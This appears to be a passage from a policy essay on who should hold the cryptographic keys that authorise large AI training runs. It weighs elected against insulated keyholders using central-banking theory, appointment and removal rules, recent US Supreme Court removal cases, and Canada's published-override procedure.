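Opposition seats provide the best protection against a wrongful release, because three members can stop it. That protection fails if the government can decide who counts as the opposition and gives the seats to a friendly minor party, or if the main parties agree, as they might during a war. Opposition seats also do not stop a majority from denying compute to its critics, since its four members are more than enough to block a run.

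Staggered elections delay a takeover. If one seat is contested each year, a party would reach five seats four years after its first victory, and its popularity might have faded by then. The delay doesn't stop a party that keeps winning for a decade. Voters with good reason to want a change can also be stuck for years with keyholders chosen by an earlier electorate.

A majority that can rewrite the law can get around all of these arrangements. If it has three allies on the seven-member board and the law still requires only five signatures, it can add two seats, fill them and release whatever it likes. If the law instead requires signatures from five-sevenths of the members, the majority has to add seven seats, which is more conspicuous but no harder once it has the votes. A legislature must be able to change which signatures the chips accept if it is to remain in charge, but it would need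 the same power to pack the board.

Delaying such changes until after the next general election would give voters a chance to reject them. This works against a government that still expects to face a fair election, but not against one that intends to make sure it never loses power, which is the kind of government the keys are meant to stop.

Supporters of democratic control can reasonably reply that insulated keyholders have the same weakness, since a majority large enough to pack an elected board can usually repeal the law that protects an unelected one. Repeal takes more effort and attracts more publicity, however, and insulation may still delay a government that wants to get around the rules but lacks the votes to change them, which is the more common case.

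### Is democracy too slow?

Another common complaint is that elections and legislatures move too slowly for AI. This complaint covers several problems, some of which have better answers than others.

Approving individual runs is the easiest keyholder decision to make answerable to voters. Large training runs take weeks or months and developers plan them well in advance, so a review of a few weeks need not add much delay if it starts early. The computation stays off while keyholders deliberate, so a slow review can wrongly block a run and deprive people of any benefits in the meantime, but it does not let a dangerous run through.

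Stopping a system that is already running is much harder than blocking it from starting, because it keeps running while keyholders deliberate. A different procedure would make sense here. For example, one keyholder could suspend a computation for 72 hours, after which the suspension would end unless two colleagues agreed to continue it. Continuing it would therefore take three keyholders, the same number whose refusal is needed to block a run. A partisan keyholder might repeatedly suspend a rival's work, so the law would have to limit repeat suspensions.

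Rules can also become outdated between votes. A threshold of 10^25 operations may soon cover too many systems, or miss dangerous ones that developers have learned to train with less computing. Yearly adjustment by the secretary is quick but gives voters less direct control, while the approval required by S. 2938 keeps Congress in charge but causes delay. A compromise would let the secretary lower the threshold immediately but require a vote in Congress to raise it, since raising it exempts more training runs. A secretary captured by a large developer could still lower the threshold to cover a smaller competitor, so Congress would also need the power to reverse reductions.

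In the last version of the complaint, critics cited by The Standard warn that slower development could make the United States less competitive with rival countries. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, but the pause would not depend on them. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the American lead. Trump said in September that the country was ahead of China "by a lot", and if he is right, it can delay somewhat and stay ahead. If the lead is a few months, an open-ended pause could erase it, whether elected politicians or appointed experts imposed the pause.

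Speed is a good reason to delegate emergency stops and technical adjustments, but a weak reason to remove voters from decisions about how much risk to accept, because those decisions don't have to be made again for every run.

### When accountability has become capture

A new government is entitled to change the board's policy, but it should do so through rules that apply to everyone, not through favours and punishments for particular applicants. A law that lowers the acceptable risk for all developers is a form of accountability, even if the previous keyholders hated it, while a telephone call from the president's office about one company's application is a sign of capture.

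Most signs will be less obvious than the telephone call. A threshold may rise shortly before an ally's project would have needed approval. A secretary may repeatedly overrule the scientific advisers without written reasons, always in the direction the president prefers. Inspections, prosecutions and forfeitures may fall mainly on companies that have criticised the government. When an election is approaching, new seats or newly accepted keys should cause more alarm if they take effect immediately than if they are postponed until after it.

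Refusal rates are useful but slow to become convincing, because there may be few applications. Suppose that five allies of the government and five critics apply in one year with runs of similar risk, and the board refuses three, all from critics. Random refusals would produce that result one time in twelve, so it is suspicious but far from proof. The chance of it happening at random two years in a row would be 1 in 144, but by then the government's allies would have had two years of computing that its critics did not.

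## Insulating keyholders from politics

Proving that a government has captured the board can take years, so a designer may prefer to keep politicians away from it. In *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, counts an agency as independent if its policymakers control their own decisions, have secure jobs and do not depend on a budget that legislators vote on every year. Much of the argument for insulation comes from central banking, and it rests more on the trouble governments have keeping promises than on experts knowing more than voters.

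### Promises that governments break

Suppose a legislature announces that no developer may start a covered run without good evidence that the model will be safe. A developer can pay for the safety work or spend the money on more chips, and it chooses the chips because it expects the government to relent. Two years later it applies for approval with a finished data centre and hardly any evidence. Thousands of jobs now depend on the site, an election is close, and any harm from the model will probably come after the vote. The government therefore has good reasons to relent, even though it also had good reasons for making the rule.

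Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and their standard example is inflation. A government that has promised stable prices is tempted to cut interest rates before an election. If firms expect this, they raise their prices in advance. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff argued that society would be better off with a central banker who is averse to inflation and whom politicians cannot later overrule. The appointment makes the promise a credible commitment, one that people can rely on because the government has made it hard to break.

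How firm keyholders would need to be depends on how much safety work costs relative to the value of the run. Suppose an approved run is worth V to the developer, safety work costs c and guarantees approval, and the government approves the run anyway with probability r if the developer skips that work. The developer gains by skipping it if r is greater than 1 − c/V. If safety work costs a tenth of the run's value, the developer will skip it only if the government gives in more than nine times in ten. If it costs half, anything better than an even chance is enough, so insulation matters most where safety work is expensive.

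Keyholders could be tempted to relent too. Tucker answers that politicians want popularity now, while technocrats want a reputation for doing the job the law gave them. This works only if the law is clear enough for people to tell whether technocrats have done that job, and if society honours those who do.

Committing to a policy can do harm if circumstances change. The economist Larry Summers told Tucker in 2017 that the case for independent central banks had weakened, since the main problem was by then too little inflation. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus economies needed after 2008, because it was unpopular with savers, who vote in large numbers. With AI, the facts could change within months. A board bound to an outdated test might block harmless models or approve dangerous ones, so the legislature would need the power to change the test openly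 for every developer, but not to relax it for one.

### When unelected officials decide better

Keyholders who keep a promise may still decide badly. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole (2004) compare decisions made by referendum, by an official who must win re-election, and by an official whom voters cannot remove. They call the unelected official a judge, but most of their argument also applies to appointed regulators.

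Maskin and Tirole's model has two periods, and in each somebody must choose between two actions. Voters have a hunch about which is better, and it is right with probability v. The official knows which is better. With probability s, she wants what voters would want if fully informed, and otherwise she wants the opposite. Both v and s are more than a half. She also enjoys holding office. If she values another term more than getting her way now, she will choose whatever is popular, even when she knows it is wrong, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering.

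The table shows how many right decisions to expect out of two, with s set at 0.75 for illustration.

| Who decides | Formula | Voters' hunch right 60% of the time | Voters' hunch right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 2v | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Unelected official | 2s | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Elected official who panders | v + s | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| Elected official who does not | s[1 + s + 2v(1 − s)] | 1.54 | 1.65 |

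An elected official who panders follows the voters' hunch before the election and her own wishes after it. If she does not pander, voters learn something about her aims from her first choice. An official who chose the unpopular action is less likely than a newcomer to share the voters' aims, so voters are more likely to get one who does if they replace her. Unelected officials therefore do best where voters know little and politicians badly want to keep their jobs.

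These figures apply when voters learn nothing before the election about whether the first decision was right. If voters might find out, pandering becomes risky. In the model, an official who values re-election twice as much as getting her way makes the right first decision, whatever her own wishes, once voters have a better than even chance of finding out in time. The expected total is then 1.75, well above what the unelected official achieves, so slow feedback is one of the main conditions that favour insulation.

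Maskin and Tirole add two more arguments for leaving decisions to unelected officials. If learning the right answer takes effort, an unelected official has more reason to make that effort, because a politician may lose her job for acting on what she learns. An unelected official is also less likely to approve an action that suits the majority but is likely to do great harm to a minority.

American evidence suggests that elections change how officials behave, though not always by making them pander. Maskin and Tirole cite Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate's finding that consumers pay less for electricity in states that elect their utility regulators. Other studies they cite suggest that elected judges are more independent than appointed ones. Voters see electricity prices every month, unlike the risk in a training run.

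### Applying the conditions to a training run

Few voters could evaluate a new model's safety tests, and doing so properly takes a lot of work. The consequences of approving a run also appear late, and those of refusing one may never be known. These points seem to favor having insulated officials approve runs. But Maskin and Tirole treat basic values as something voters know fairly well, so the case for insulation is much weaker when deciding how much risk to accept. Dahl also thought experts had no special authority on that question.

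The minority condition fits well when a governing party wants to train a surveillance model for use against its opponents, because insulated keyholders could protect those opponents by refusing to approve the run. It fits less well when a run risks a catastrophe that threatens everyone. Foreigners and future generations would be among those threatened and cannot vote, but keyholders would not necessarily represent them unless the law required it.

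The model's least realistic assumption for AI is that the official knows the right answer. If she is right about the facts only 70 per cent of the time and s is still 0.75, she makes the right decision 60 per cent of the time, no better than the less informed voters in the table. Insulating experts helps only if they are considerably better than the public at judging an AI model, and methods for testing frontier models are still immature.

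Two of the paper's conclusions also count against insulated keyholders. Maskin and Tirole think elected officials, or perhaps voters themselves, should make the most important decisions. An official facing a historic choice cares less about keeping her job, so she panders less, and voters can remove her later if she seems to have the wrong aims. But the advantage of electing her comes entirely from later decisions, because an elected official who does not pander makes the same first choice as an unelected one. If the first choice could be irreversible, the chance to replace her is worth much less. The wish to be remembered could also lead a president to approve a reckless project.

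They also conclude that unelected officials should have less discretion than elected ones, whose choices at least give voters information about them. The seven-member board fits this fairly well, since it can only refuse what others propose.

### Reputation as a substitute for elections

Maskin and Tirole's judge does what she thinks is right. Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) assumes instead that unelected officials care about their reputation for talent, either because it leads to good jobs or for its own sake. It assumes that politicians want only to do well enough to be re-elected.

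In this model, results depend on ability, effort and luck. The official decides how hard to work before discovering how able he is at the task, and outsiders see only the result. A bureaucrat gains from every improvement, but a politician gains nothing more from beating the re-election threshold by a wide margin. If ability varies widely between people, a good result is strong evidence of ability, so the bureaucrat works harder. The politician works less hard, because her effort has less influence on whether she passes the threshold.

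If office and reputation are equally valuable, the reward for a little more effort is proportional to A/(A + N) for the bureaucrat and 1/√(2π(A + N)) for the politician, where A is the variance of ability and N is the variance of luck. When A is 1 and N is 0, these values are 1 for the bureaucrat and 0.40 for the politician. When N is 9, they fall to 0.10 and 0.13, so neither has much incentive to make an effort.

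Keyholders' decisions would be relatively hard to judge, since nobody sees what a refused model would have done. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that poor monitoring weakens both elected and unelected officials and favours neither, whereas Maskin and Tirole find that slow feedback favours unelected ones. They disagree because they assume different motives. When results are hard to see, insulation can work well with conscientious keyholders, but it does little to motivate those who mainly want to look good.

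Alesina and Tabellini expect professional peers to judge a bureaucrat's technical work better than voters could. In AI, many of those peers work for the companies whose runs the board would review. One of those companies might also be a board member's next employer, so a reputation for refusing runs could hurt the member's career. Alesina and Tabellini's companion paper favours bureaucrats where vested interests have a lot at stake, as developers do here, but that advantage would shrink if keyholders expected to work for developers later.

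They also consider officials who divide money among three voters. A politician who needs two votes gives half to each of two people and nothing to the third. A bureaucrat can do better if the law clearly defines a fair division, but otherwise he may divide the money arbitrarily. Stuti Khemani found that in India, a non-political commission shared revenue among the states more equitably than one that included politicians. Keyholders would also hand out something valuable, so the law should at least require them to apply the same safety test to every developer.

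### Tucker's tests for delegation

Tucker does not think expertise is enough to justify insulation. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. Credible commitment is a better reason, but he does not think it is enough either, because nearly every part of government has trouble making credible commitments.

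Tucker's book sets seven conditions, which the economics blog Money and Banking reprints in its post *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*. He developed them mainly with central banks and financial regulators in mind. The verdicts below extend them to keyholders as the current proposals describe them.

| Condition | Do compute keyholders meet it? |
|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Not yet. It could set a maximum chance of catastrophe, but nobody can measure that chance reliably |
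| Public preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost | Partly. The cost could be enormous, but opinion is still forming |
| The government has trouble committing itself to a settled policy | Yes, once there is a settled policy |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can assess their use | Mostly not. The hardware has no prototype, though some outside experts exist |
| The agency makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | No, if keyholders decide how much risk is acceptable |
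| Legislators can oversee the agency and the policy | Doubtful where the evidence is secret |
| Society can reward officials with esteem | Doubtful, because correct refusals are hard to recognise |

The legislature could improve some of these verdicts by setting the acceptable risk itself, so that keyholders no longer make the largest choice of values. Keyholders would still affect the distribution of power, because a refusal may determine which company or country has the most capable AI. On a strict reading, no keyholder could meet Tucker's fifth condition. On a more generous reading, legislators make the choice when they write the rule, and the board only applies it.

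Comparing keyholders to central banks makes insulating them from politics look easier to justify than it is. In the United Kingdom, politicians set the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rates to meet it. Anyone can check the inflation figures, and the Bank can correct a mistaken rate at a later meeting. Bank supervision, which means checking whether individual banks are sound, is closer to what keyholders would do. Supervisors keep a bank's condition confidential and often have vague goals, so legislators cannot judge their work until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it incompatible with democratic values. Keyholders would also rely on confidential evidence, and they could not recall a model whose weights had spread.

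Tucker also says that independent agencies should not be able to impose ruinous fines or restrict people's freedoms more than their goal requires. Refusing a training run could be as ruinous as such a fine for a company that had borrowed heavily to train one model. A board that followed his principle would refuse outright only if no milder condition, such as tighter security or a smaller run, would make the risk acceptable.

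Tucker thinks a task that cannot meet his conditions should stay under political control, which would rule out a fully independent board for now. The Money and Banking post applies the conditions less strictly. It finds that the Federal Reserve falls short on several of them, especially in its work on financial stability, but still supports the Fed's independence because of the commitment problem. It recommends narrowing and clarifying the Fed's powers, which would be a sensible first step for keyholders too.

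### A civilian board of AI experts

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board that would pass some of these tests. The report assumes that the US government has taken over AGI development and merged it into one project, without arguing that it should. The board would be a civilian-led group of technical experts, and an act of Congress would give it binding authority over training larger models and using them in research. Because the government would be both developer and regulator, insulation would matter more than for a board that licensed private companies.

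The project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, at several checkpoints: before and after the main training, before any internal use of the model, and before giving the model access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, a supermajority of the board would have to agree before work continued. A simple majority would be enough for minor, reversible decisions. The president could order an immediate halt to training but could not take the project past a checkpoint without the board's approval.

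Repeated votes make it more likely that a safe model will be rejected at some point. If each checkpoint used the five-of-seven rule and the error rate from earlier, a safe model would have a 47 per cent chance of failing at least one of four independent votes. The engineers could return with better evidence, so a failed vote might only delay the model. Four votes would not necessarily give much more protection against a well-hidden flaw, because the board could miss the same flaw every time.

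Hastings-Woodhouse wants experts to have binding votes because advice is easy to ignore. In 1945 four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which counselled the US president on nuclear matters, including the use of the bomb against Japan. They were not full members, and nobody had to follow their recommendations. The argument is a reasonable reply to Tucker's preference for published advice, but the example fits it poorly because the panel supported using the bomb, while many other Manhattan Project scientists opposed it. Binding votes for those four would not have helped the dissenters, so the choice of experts mattered at least as much as their powers.

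To avoid concentrating too much power in the board, she would limit it to technical safety and leave strategy to others. For instance, the board could stop training but could not decide whether to negotiate with a rival country afterwards. She admits there is no "bright line" between technical safety and strategy. Worries about falling behind could affect how much risk members tolerate, even unintentionally. Assessing whether a model is safe to use for intelligence forecasts may also involve asking how adversaries would react to those forecasts.

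The problem goes further than she suggests, because she also wants the board to set the acceptable level of risk, which is a value judgment however qualified its members are. She expects that engineers may be unable to produce convincing safety cases for very advanced models before they know how to train them, and concludes that pauses are likely. A board that kept to its technical remit could therefore halt the country's main AI project during a race with China, which would be a major strategic decision. Congress could reduce the problem by setting the acceptable risk in law, but somebody would still have to judge whether uncertain evidence met that standard.

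Choosing the experts is also difficult. Nuclear safety has recognised specialists, but Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that expertise in large-scale AI risk is much less well established. Even distinguished machine learning researchers may lack it. In one survey she cites of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and the rest tended to perceive the risk differently. She would choose people with specific knowledge of these dangers. But selecting for this knowledge may also select for a particular attitude, since people who already worry about catastrophe have more reason to study it.

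### The charge of elite rule

A board chosen this way could easily consist of people who trained at the same universities, worked at the same few companies and read the same papers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from organisations independent of the leading laboratories, including METR, which evaluates AI models. She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned METR's work, which shows how small the field is, though it need not make METR's staff biased.

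Shared backgrounds weaken the quorum rule. With seven independent members, the five-of-seven board releases about 0.5 per cent of dangerous runs. If all seven share a blind spot that leads them to approve one dangerous run in ten, the rate rises to about 10 per cent, even if they are just as careful with the other nine. Recruiting from other professions could help, but only if the recruits know enough to challenge the specialists.

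Experts may also accept more or less risk than the public would. Hastings-Woodhouse cites surveys in which machine-learning researchers, safety researchers and people at the leading laboratories disagree about how likely catastrophe is and how soon AGI will arrive. These surveys compare experts with each other, so they do not show which group is closest to public opinion. They do suggest that whoever selects the board's members can influence its decisions without giving it instructions.

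Tucker objects to unelected power because its failures may gradually damage trust in the system of government. Voters can replace elected politicians who fail without losing faith in the system. "But we cannot vote out our unelected governors," he writes. A board that approved a disastrous model, or blocked a valuable one for years, could do this kind of damage.

Delegation can also make politicians less accountable. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, model legislators who can decide a policy themselves or leave it to an expert, and identify conditions in which delegating gives them plausible deniability. Alesina and Tabellini observe elsewhere that politicians often use independent central banks as scapegoats. Similarly, a president who privately wanted a project stopped might let the seven scientists who hold the keys take the blame.

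Defenders of insulation can point out that democracies already let unelected judges block elected governments, and many citizens accept this because the judges apply laws that others wrote. Experts who can only refuse also have less power to abuse than a president who controls the keys. Legislators can still change the law, and can require the board to explain its reasoning and publish the principles it follows. Politicians are often an elite too, with shared schools, donors and careers.

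The comparison with judges is limited because courts have centuries of precedent and a large profession that can criticise their reasoning, while AI safety has few agreed standards. The power to refuse can also do harm if members use it to protect a former employer from competitors. The case for insulation is much stronger for a narrow judgement about evidence than for letting experts decide what risks the public should run.

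One sign that the board was exceeding those limits would be members changing the acceptable level of risk without asking the legislature, or refusing a run because of its effect on jobs when the law mentioned only safety. Tucker thinks central bankers should keep out of public debates that have little to do with their mandate, and the same restraint would suit keyholders. He also thinks that in an emergency legislators had never imagined, an agency should consult elected politicians before using its powers in a new way. Keyholders who didn't consult them first would be claiming more authority than they had been given.

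Other warning signs are easier to count. If most board members come from the same two or three companies and return to them afterwards, investigators could check whether those companies get approval more often for runs of similar risk. Legislators could also ask the board to state in advance what evidence would show that it was doing badly, such as missing more than a set share of planted flaws. If the board refused, it would be asking for trust without giving legislators a way to test it.

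## Setting appointments, terms, removal and override

A body's independence depends on who nominates its members, who confirms them, how long they serve, who can dismiss them and why, who pays for its work, and who can overrule its decisions. Legislators settle each of these separately, so they could insulate keyholders on some points and keep them closely answerable on others. These arrangements differ among four institutions that most people would call independent.

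| | Who chooses | Term | Who can dismiss | Who can overrule a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve, governors | President nominates, Senate confirms | 14 years, staggered | President, for cause | Congress, by passing a law |
| European Central Bank (ECB), executive board | National leaders, by qualified majority | 8 years, not renewable | EU Court of Justice, at the ECB's request | Nobody, short of a treaty change |
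| German Constitutional Court | Each chamber of parliament elects half, by two-thirds | 12 years, not renewable | Federal president, if two-thirds of the judges agree | Two-thirds of both chambers, by amending the constitution |
| Bank of Canada, governor | The bank's directors, with cabinet approval | 7 years | Nobody, during good behaviour | Finance minister, by published directive |

Central banks fund themselves largely from interest on the assets they own, which keyholders could not do. If legislators voted on the board's budget every year, they could question its work regularly but also punish it for an unpopular decision. Deep budget cuts would stop runs because nobody would have time to review them, so threatening cuts would be more useful to a government that wants less AI development than to one that wants more. Fees from developers would free the board from the legislature but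 make it depend on a handful of companies. Charging for every application, approved or not, would at least remove the financial reward for approving. A five-year grant is a reasonable compromise, since legislators would still review the budget but could not easily cut it in response to one decision.

### Who chooses the members

If an elected president nominates keyholders, voters know whom to blame for bad ones. Scientific academies could nominate them instead, which would exclude the president but give the choice to the small professional circle that critics of expert rule distrust. Nominating usually matters more than confirming, because a legislature that confirms can only accept or reject the candidates it is given.

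Rejecting nominees has an unusually large effect on the seven-member board because an empty seat works like a permanent refusal. With one seat empty, five of the remaining six members must sign. At the invented error rate used earlier, the board would then wrongly block 34 per cent of safe runs instead of 15 per cent. With two seats empty, it would block 67 per cent. With three empty, it could approve nothing, so a Senate majority could stop frontier training by refusing to confirm members.

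Requiring a supermajority makes the government find candidates whom part of the opposition can accept. In Germany, the main parties therefore usually agree on a package in which each names some of the judges. Voters have little say over the result, but no single party can take over the court. The bargaining sometimes fails, as it did in July 2025, when many Christian Democrats refused to vote for Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor whom their Social Democratic coalition partners had nominated. She withdrew, and the Bundestag elected three judges in September. The court kept working because German judges stay on until their successors take office, a rule that would also suit keyholders.

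A two-thirds rule for appointments is a safeguard only where no party or alliance can reach two-thirds by itself. In Hungary, Fidesz and its ally did. The rule also needs to be hard to repeal. In 2024, German legislators wrote the Constitutional Court's size and its judges' terms into the constitution but left the two-thirds rule in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority could repeal. The US Congress would find the rule hard to copy, because the Senate confirms nominees by simple majority and could undo a stricter Senate rule by the same margin.

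### How long a takeover takes

Suppose the seven keyholders serve 14-year terms, as Federal Reserve governors do, with one term ending every two years. If seats open only when terms end, a president fills two seats in four years, three in six, and four in eight. Blocking a run takes three keyholders, and approving one takes five. A president who serves two full terms could therefore appoint enough keyholders to block a run, but appointing enough to approve one would take ten years, so the same party would have to win a third election.

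This assumes that the president starts with no allies and that every member serves a full term. The table relaxes those assumptions.

| Situation | Time to block (three seats) | Time to release (five seats) |
|---|---|---|
| 14-year terms, all served in full | 6 years | 10 years |
| The same, with two allies already on the board or two early departures | 2 years | 6 years |
| 7-year terms, all served in full | 3 years | 5 years |
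| Removal at will | At once, by dismissing three members | As soon as the Senate confirms enough replacements |

(The second row counts only allies and departures in seats that would not have come vacant anyway during those years.)

Federal Reserve governors often leave early for better-paid work. Donald Trump, in his first term, and Joe Biden each appointed four new governors to the seven-member board in four years, twice as many as the ordinary schedule provides. An early vacancy can also lead to a long appointment. According to *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, Biden appointed Lisa Cook in 2022 to serve the last two years of another governor's term. A year later, he nominated her for a full term, which ends in 2038.

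To preserve the appointment schedule, the law could require each president to name a standby when appointing a keyholder. If the keyholder left early, the standby would serve out the term. The sitting president would not gain an extra appointment, and so would have less reason to press a keyholder to resign.

Long terms reduce accountability and may be less suitable for AI than for banking. A keyholder who began a 14-year term in 2012 would finish it in 2026, having taken office ten years before ChatGPT was released. Halving the term would keep members' knowledge more current, but it would also halve the time needed for a takeover. Allowing a second term would give members a reason to please whoever reappoints them, but if they could serve only one, they would have a reason to please their next employer.

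### Removal after Trump v. Slaughter

A 14-year term gives an official little protection if the president can dismiss them at will. Before the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Congress could often prevent that by allowing dismissal only for cause. The precedent was *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates competition and consumer protection. The FTC's five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the statute let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

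In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of these faults. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled against her six to three, struck down the commissioners' protection from removal and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

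Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion relies on a chain of accountability like the one behind the Sanders and Casar bill. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to him, and he can answer to voters for them only if he can dismiss them. The majority added that officials protected from the president often become more subservient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues dissented, pointing out that the Constitution has no provision on dismissing such officials and that Congress created its first modern independent agency in 1887.

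The majority's reasoning suits an agency that carries out the president's programme, but it works badly for keyholders because the president is one of the people they are supposed to restrain. Even so, a new American board would probably fall under the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for legislators, the Court considers it an executive act when an agency carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. A board would be doing this if it refused a company permission to train a model.

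The ruling also undermines Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a civilian board of experts to oversee a government-run AGI project, because the president could probably dismiss members who refused to let the project proceed past a checkpoint.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate can still refuse to confirm nominees, and that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. The five-of-seven rule is a supermajority requirement. If the law also barred temporary members, a president who dismissed all seven keyholders could not release anything until the Senate had confirmed five new ones. That might take only weeks if the president's party controlled the Senate.

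The president might not need to replace anyone, though, because members who know they could be fired for refusing may sign. A president could block a rival's run even more easily, by dismissing three members and leaving their seats empty.

Congress could also provide in the original law that the board's power to approve runs would lapse if a court struck down its members' protection from removal. Covered runs would then stay blocked until Congress acted. Adding such a condition later would be much harder. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, observed that a president would probably veto a law reducing his power over agencies, so Congress might need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to pass it.

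### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Supreme Court upheld the same kind of protection for Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency had accused Governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud, and Trump announced her dismissal days later. Roberts again wrote for the majority, this time five to four, and the ruling let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued.

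The government argued that courts could not review the president's decision that he had cause. The Court disagreed, because without review, for-cause protection would have become employment at will. It declined to define cause fully but set a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's work. A president may dismiss a governor who is unfit for the job but may not use an accusation as an excuse to appoint someone he likes better. He must also tell the governor what the evidence is and let her respond before he decides. The Court ruled on the narrow ground that Trump had not done this, and did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong.

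Trump then restarted the process. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that in October 2026 he set up a committee to investigate Cook and ordered a closed White House hearing for 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. The hearing is now due on 14 December, according to a law firm's summary, Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, is one of the three people who will recommend whether Trump has cause to remove her. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports that Cook denies the allegations and that her lawyer says she has no legal obligation to attend.

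The protection has so far kept Cook in her job for fifteen months after the president tried to dismiss her. It has not shielded her from pressure, and a keyholder facing a similar investigation might find it easier to sign. The case also shows that a keyholder law should specify whether conduct before the appointment can justify dismissal, who establishes the facts, and what happens to the member's key during the dispute. In Slaughter's case, the Court let the dismissal take effect while she sued. Doing the same with a keyholder would be dangerous, because a replacement could sign for a run that finished before the court ruled. The chips should reject a replacement's signature until the court rules.

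A new board would struggle to claim the Federal Reserve's exception. The Court justified it by citing the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely free of presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for similar founding-era precedents when it judges other agencies, and there is no obvious one for licensing large computations.

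Congress could give the keys to the Federal Reserve. Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* quotes the majority as seeing no reason why the central bank should be "trapped in amber", so its work can change to some extent. But the exception rests on keeping politics out of monetary policy, and the *Slaughter* dissenters had already asked how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble the early banks to keep the exception. Adding AI licensing could put the protection of monetary policy at risk too. Federal judges with life tenure would be harder to dismiss, but few could assess a safety case, and courts can take on only a limited range of administrative work.

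The exception for the Federal Reserve is less fragile than the narrow vote makes it look. Of the four dissenters in *Cook*, only Justice Clarence Thomas was prepared to extend the *Slaughter* rule to it. The others mainly objected that the Court was deciding too much too early.

### Protection by treaty

European governments put the ECB's independence in an EU treaty, which they can change only if every member state ratifies the amendment. A party therefore cannot gain control of the bank by winning a national election, and no single government can dismiss a member of its executive board.

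The treaty also protects the heads of national central banks, who vote on the euro's interest rates. In 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption office suspected the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, of bribery and barred him from his duties. The EU Court of Justice annulled the ban in 2019 because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct. A Latvian court convicted him in 2023. An outside court can stop a government from removing a keyholder on invented charges, but it may also return a corrupt keyholder to work while the evidence is incomplete.

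Keyholders working for an international body would not be officers of the United States, so *Slaughter* would not obviously give the president power to dismiss them. The president could instead try to leave the treaty establishing the body, as George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. Most treaties deter withdrawal much less than the euro does, because a country leaving the euro would have to replace its currency. Putting the board's rules in a treaty would also make them very hard to update.

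### Canada's published override

Canada's government can overrule the central bank as long as it does so in public. This rule grew out of the Coyne affair. James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada from 1955, kept interest rates high while unemployment rose. Ministers told Parliament that monetary policy was the bank's responsibility, which spared them the blame. In 1961, John Diefenbaker's government asked Coyne to resign, partly because the bank had increased his pension, and he refused.

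The government had no power to dismiss him, so it introduced a bill declaring his post vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill without hearing him. The Senate, where the opposition had a majority, heard him and rejected the bill. He then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, accepted the job on the understanding that the government had the final say. If the government wanted a different monetary policy, it would have to direct the bank openly, and the governor would then be expected to resign.

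Parliament wrote the power to direct the Bank of Canada into law in 1967. Under section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act, the finance minister can give the bank a written directive after consulting the governor and getting the cabinet's approval. The directive must be in specific terms and for a specified period, and the bank must obey it. The government must publish it immediately in the Canada Gazette, its official journal, and lay it before Parliament within fifteen days or, if Parliament is not sitting, soon after it next sits.

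No minister has ever issued such a directive. Publicity may have deterred them, because a directive would alarm investors and the governor would probably leave. Governors may also have given way in private to avoid receiving one. Both explanations fit the lack of directives, so it is weak evidence that the bank has always made its own decisions.

### Overriding a refused training run

If three keyholders refused a run and the government disagreed, a Canadian-style rule would let the minister issue a directive specifying the developer, the data centre, the maximum amount of computation and an expiry date. The government would publish the directive with the board's reasons for refusing. If those reasons were secret, it would still have to disclose that it had overridden the board and the size of the run.

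The Canadian procedure would need to change so that the legislature votes before the run starts, because a dangerous model may be impossible to recall. In the United States, Congress would have to pass a law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions by a resolution that never goes to the president.

An override of this kind may also suit American law better than protection from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies work. Congress could try to write such a rule, forbidding keyholders to act on a president's instruction unless it was in writing and public. Nobody has tested whether the Court would accept it, and a president who could dismiss the keyholders might not need to put anything in writing.

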